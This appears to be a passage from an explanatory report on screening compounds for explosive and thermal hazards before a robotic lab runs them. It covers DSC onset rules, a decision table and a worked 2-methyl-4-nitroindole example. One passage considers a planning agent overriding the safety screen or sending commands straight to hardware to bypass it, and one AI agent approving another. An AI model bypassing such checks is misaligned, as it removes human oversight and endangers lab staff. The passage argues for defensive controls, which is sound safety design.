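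Even a reliable onset temperature does not establish a safe working temperature. Under the "100-degree rule", a process is considered safe without further testing if it runs at least 100 °C below the nearest heat release in DSC. O.R.E.O.S. uses the same margin. It assigns 8 points to compounds with an onset below 125 °C and recommends keeping them at or below room temperature until more data are available. However, CSB recommends proper assessment and testing rather than such rules of thumb.

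The rule often works, but it can fail when a compound's activation energy is low. AstraZeneca's DSC detects heat release of about 20 watts per kilogram or more. Suppose a compound reaches that level at 180 °C and has an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol. At 80 °C, it would release only about 0.01 watts per kilogram, and even with perfect insulation it would take about three weeks to run away. With an activation energy of 50 kJ/mol, it would take about a day. A compound whose decomposition speeds itself up may not follow this calculation.

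The rule also depends on how reliable the starting temperature is. Optima Belle used similar reasoning with the data sheet's 240 °C, roughly 100 °C above its steam temperature, but the runaway began at about 83 °C. If the company had applied the rule to the DSC onset of 114 °C, the limit would have been 14 °C, and the process would clearly have needed more testing.

### A table a machine can apply

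The Vertex and AstraZeneca procedures can be combined into one table. The program reads the table from the top and stops at the first row that fits the compound. Amounts include any stock of the substance already in the laboratory.

| What the screen knows | Amount | Output | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, amount or heating plan missing | any | refer | nothing runs |
| On the laboratory's list of prohibited substances or reactions | any | refuse | nothing runs |
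| Higher-risk class, or more than one explosophore | up to 100 mg | test | make only enough for DSC; no dry heating, impact or sealed heating |
| Same | over 100 mg | refer | not isolated; at least five times its weight of solvent |
| One explosophore, lower-risk class | up to 5 g | limit | no dry heating, impact or sealed heating |
| Same | over 5 g, up to 10 g | test | make only enough for DSC |
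| Same | over 10 g | test, then refer | not isolated; at least twice its weight of solvent |
| No explosophore, but gas release is a concern | up to 25 g | refer | nothing runs |
| No explosophore | over 25 g | test | make only enough for DSC |
| No explosophore and no other flag | up to 25 g | allow | as planned |

The screen should place compounds flagged by other checks, such as those for a hazardous neighbour, an unfamiliar bond or a high computed energy, in the higher-risk rows until someone has measured them. A reliable DSC result can then move a compound to a lower-risk row, but a compound with an onset below 150 °C and more than 150 J/g should still go to a specialist, as it does at Vertex. Azides should keep their quantity limits even after a mild result, because AstraZeneca limits them even when they release less than 800 J/g.

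The screen should be more cautious when data are missing. If the onset is unknown, it assumes the lowest band, and if the amount is unclear, it uses the most the ingredients could make. If a calculation times out, the run waits, because otherwise a server failure could let the synthesis go ahead without a completed safety check.

The screen should also record a reason for each decision. An entry might read: "Limited to 50 mg. One nitro group. Onset not measured; scored as below 125 °C. No drying with heat." Each entry should show which values are measured, predicted or assumed, and which version of the rules applied. CSB cites industry guidance that companies should document why they accept a risk or reject a recommendation. The record would also help a chemist reviewing the decision months later.

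People will sometimes have good reasons to override the screen, but the planning agent should not be able to. The agent can submit new evidence or a safer plan, but an authorised person must approve the override, using credentials the agent cannot use. The robot's controller should check for that approval itself, because otherwise an agent that can send commands directly to the hardware could bypass the screen.

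A second AI agent should not be able to grant the approval either, because two agents built on the same model could easily make the same mistake about a compound. In the Texas Tech accident, the student had asked peers for advice, and no policy prompted students to ask the supervising professor, according to DCHAS. Each approval should also be valid only for the amount, temperature and state that the person reviewed, so that permission for 50 mg in solution cannot carry over to 20 g of dry powder.

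### 2-Methyl-4-nitroindole at 50 mg and 20 grams

2-Methyl-4-nitroindole is a convenient test of the whole process because AstraZeneca has published results for it. Suppose a screen has no record of the compound, and a planner wants to evaporate its solvent, heat the solid overnight at 80 °C in a capped vial and scrape it out. The planner requests 50 mg for one project and 20 g for another.

The first step is to list the substances. If the route could add a second nitro group, the dinitro by-product needs its own entry because AstraZeneca puts dinitroaromatics in its higher-risk class. The lookup returns no results, which is not evidence for or against a hazard. The structure check then finds one nitro group.

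The formula, C₉H₈N₂O₂, has nine carbons for that one group, so the compound passes the rule of six. Its molar mass is 176.2 g/mol, and its oxygen balance is −1600 × (18 + 4 − 2) / 176.2 = −182. The exemption in OSHA's rules requires a value below −200, so the compound does not qualify.

A program that left the two nitrogens out of the molecular weight would instead give an oxygen balance of −216 and wrongly exempt the compound. Priestley, Battilocchio and colleagues (2023) point out in *Correction to “Safety Considerations and Proposed Workflow for Laboratory Scale Chemical Synthesis by Ball Milling”* that the molecular weight must include all the atoms, not just carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. They also advise caution with any material whose oxygen balance is above −200.

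A nitro group on an aromatic ring typically releases around 300 kJ/mol, or about 1,700 J/g in this molecule. Even 200 kJ/mol would be 1,140 J/g, well above the 800 J/g threshold. At 1,700 J/g, the small batch could release 85 joules and the large one 34,000.

The amount of gas differs just as much. If each molecule produced two molecules of gas, 50 mg in a vial with 10 mL of free space would add about 1.4 bar at room temperature. The larger batch would add about 56 bar in a vessel with 100 mL of free space. Heat from the decomposition would raise both pressures.

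No decomposition onset temperature is available yet, so the screen assigns it the worst score, 8 points. The oxygen balance adds 4 points, the rule of six 2 and the nitro group 8, and the scale adds 1 or 2 more.

| Procedure | 50 mg | 20 g |
|---|---|---|
| O.R.E.O.S. with the worst onset | 23, medium | 24, medium |
| Vertex | no DSC required | DSC required |
| AstraZeneca (lower-risk class) | may be isolated; no dry heating or impact | consult the safety group; keep in at least 40 g of solvent |
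| Decision table | limit | test, then refer |

The 50 mg run can go ahead with changes. The robot removes the solvent without heating the dry solid, skips the overnight heating and collects the product with a plastic tool. If the compound has to be heated to 80 °C, the robot can heat it in solution. In 2 grams of solvent, the full 85 joules would warm the mixture by about 21 K.

The 20-gram run has to wait while the robot makes a few milligrams for DSC. If DSC measures 1,500 J/g with an onset of 230 °C (invented figures), the onset score falls from 8 points to 2, and the totals become 17 for the 50 mg batch and 18 for the 20-gram batch. Although only one point separates them, the small batch is now a low hazard and the large one is still medium.

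With an onset of 230 °C, the compound narrowly passes Yoshida's impact formula, scoring −0.09. Pfizer's stricter version would flag it because its energy exceeds the limit of about 700 J/g at that temperature. The onset is too high to trigger Vertex's specialist rule. AstraZeneca's procedure would continue to a Fallhammer test because the energy is above 800 J/g, and then to its pressure test. With the United Nations time/pressure test, these tests would use 18.8 grams, nearly the whole batch.

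AstraZeneca's results support the caution at 20 grams, since the dry compound failed both the pressure test and the Koenen test. The company also ranked controlled small-scale work as lower risk, which fits the decision to allow 50 mg with limits.

A specialist reviewing the larger request would also have to consider the schedule. Stanford EHS's *Scale Up Safety* (2023) advises monitoring scaled-up reactions continuously and not running them unattended, so an overnight run would be a poor choice even with the compound dissolved. Tickner and colleagues recommend replacing compounds classed as explosives or using them directly in the next step without isolating them. If the next step can start from a solution, the planner may still be able to use all 20 grams without the robot handling the dry solid.
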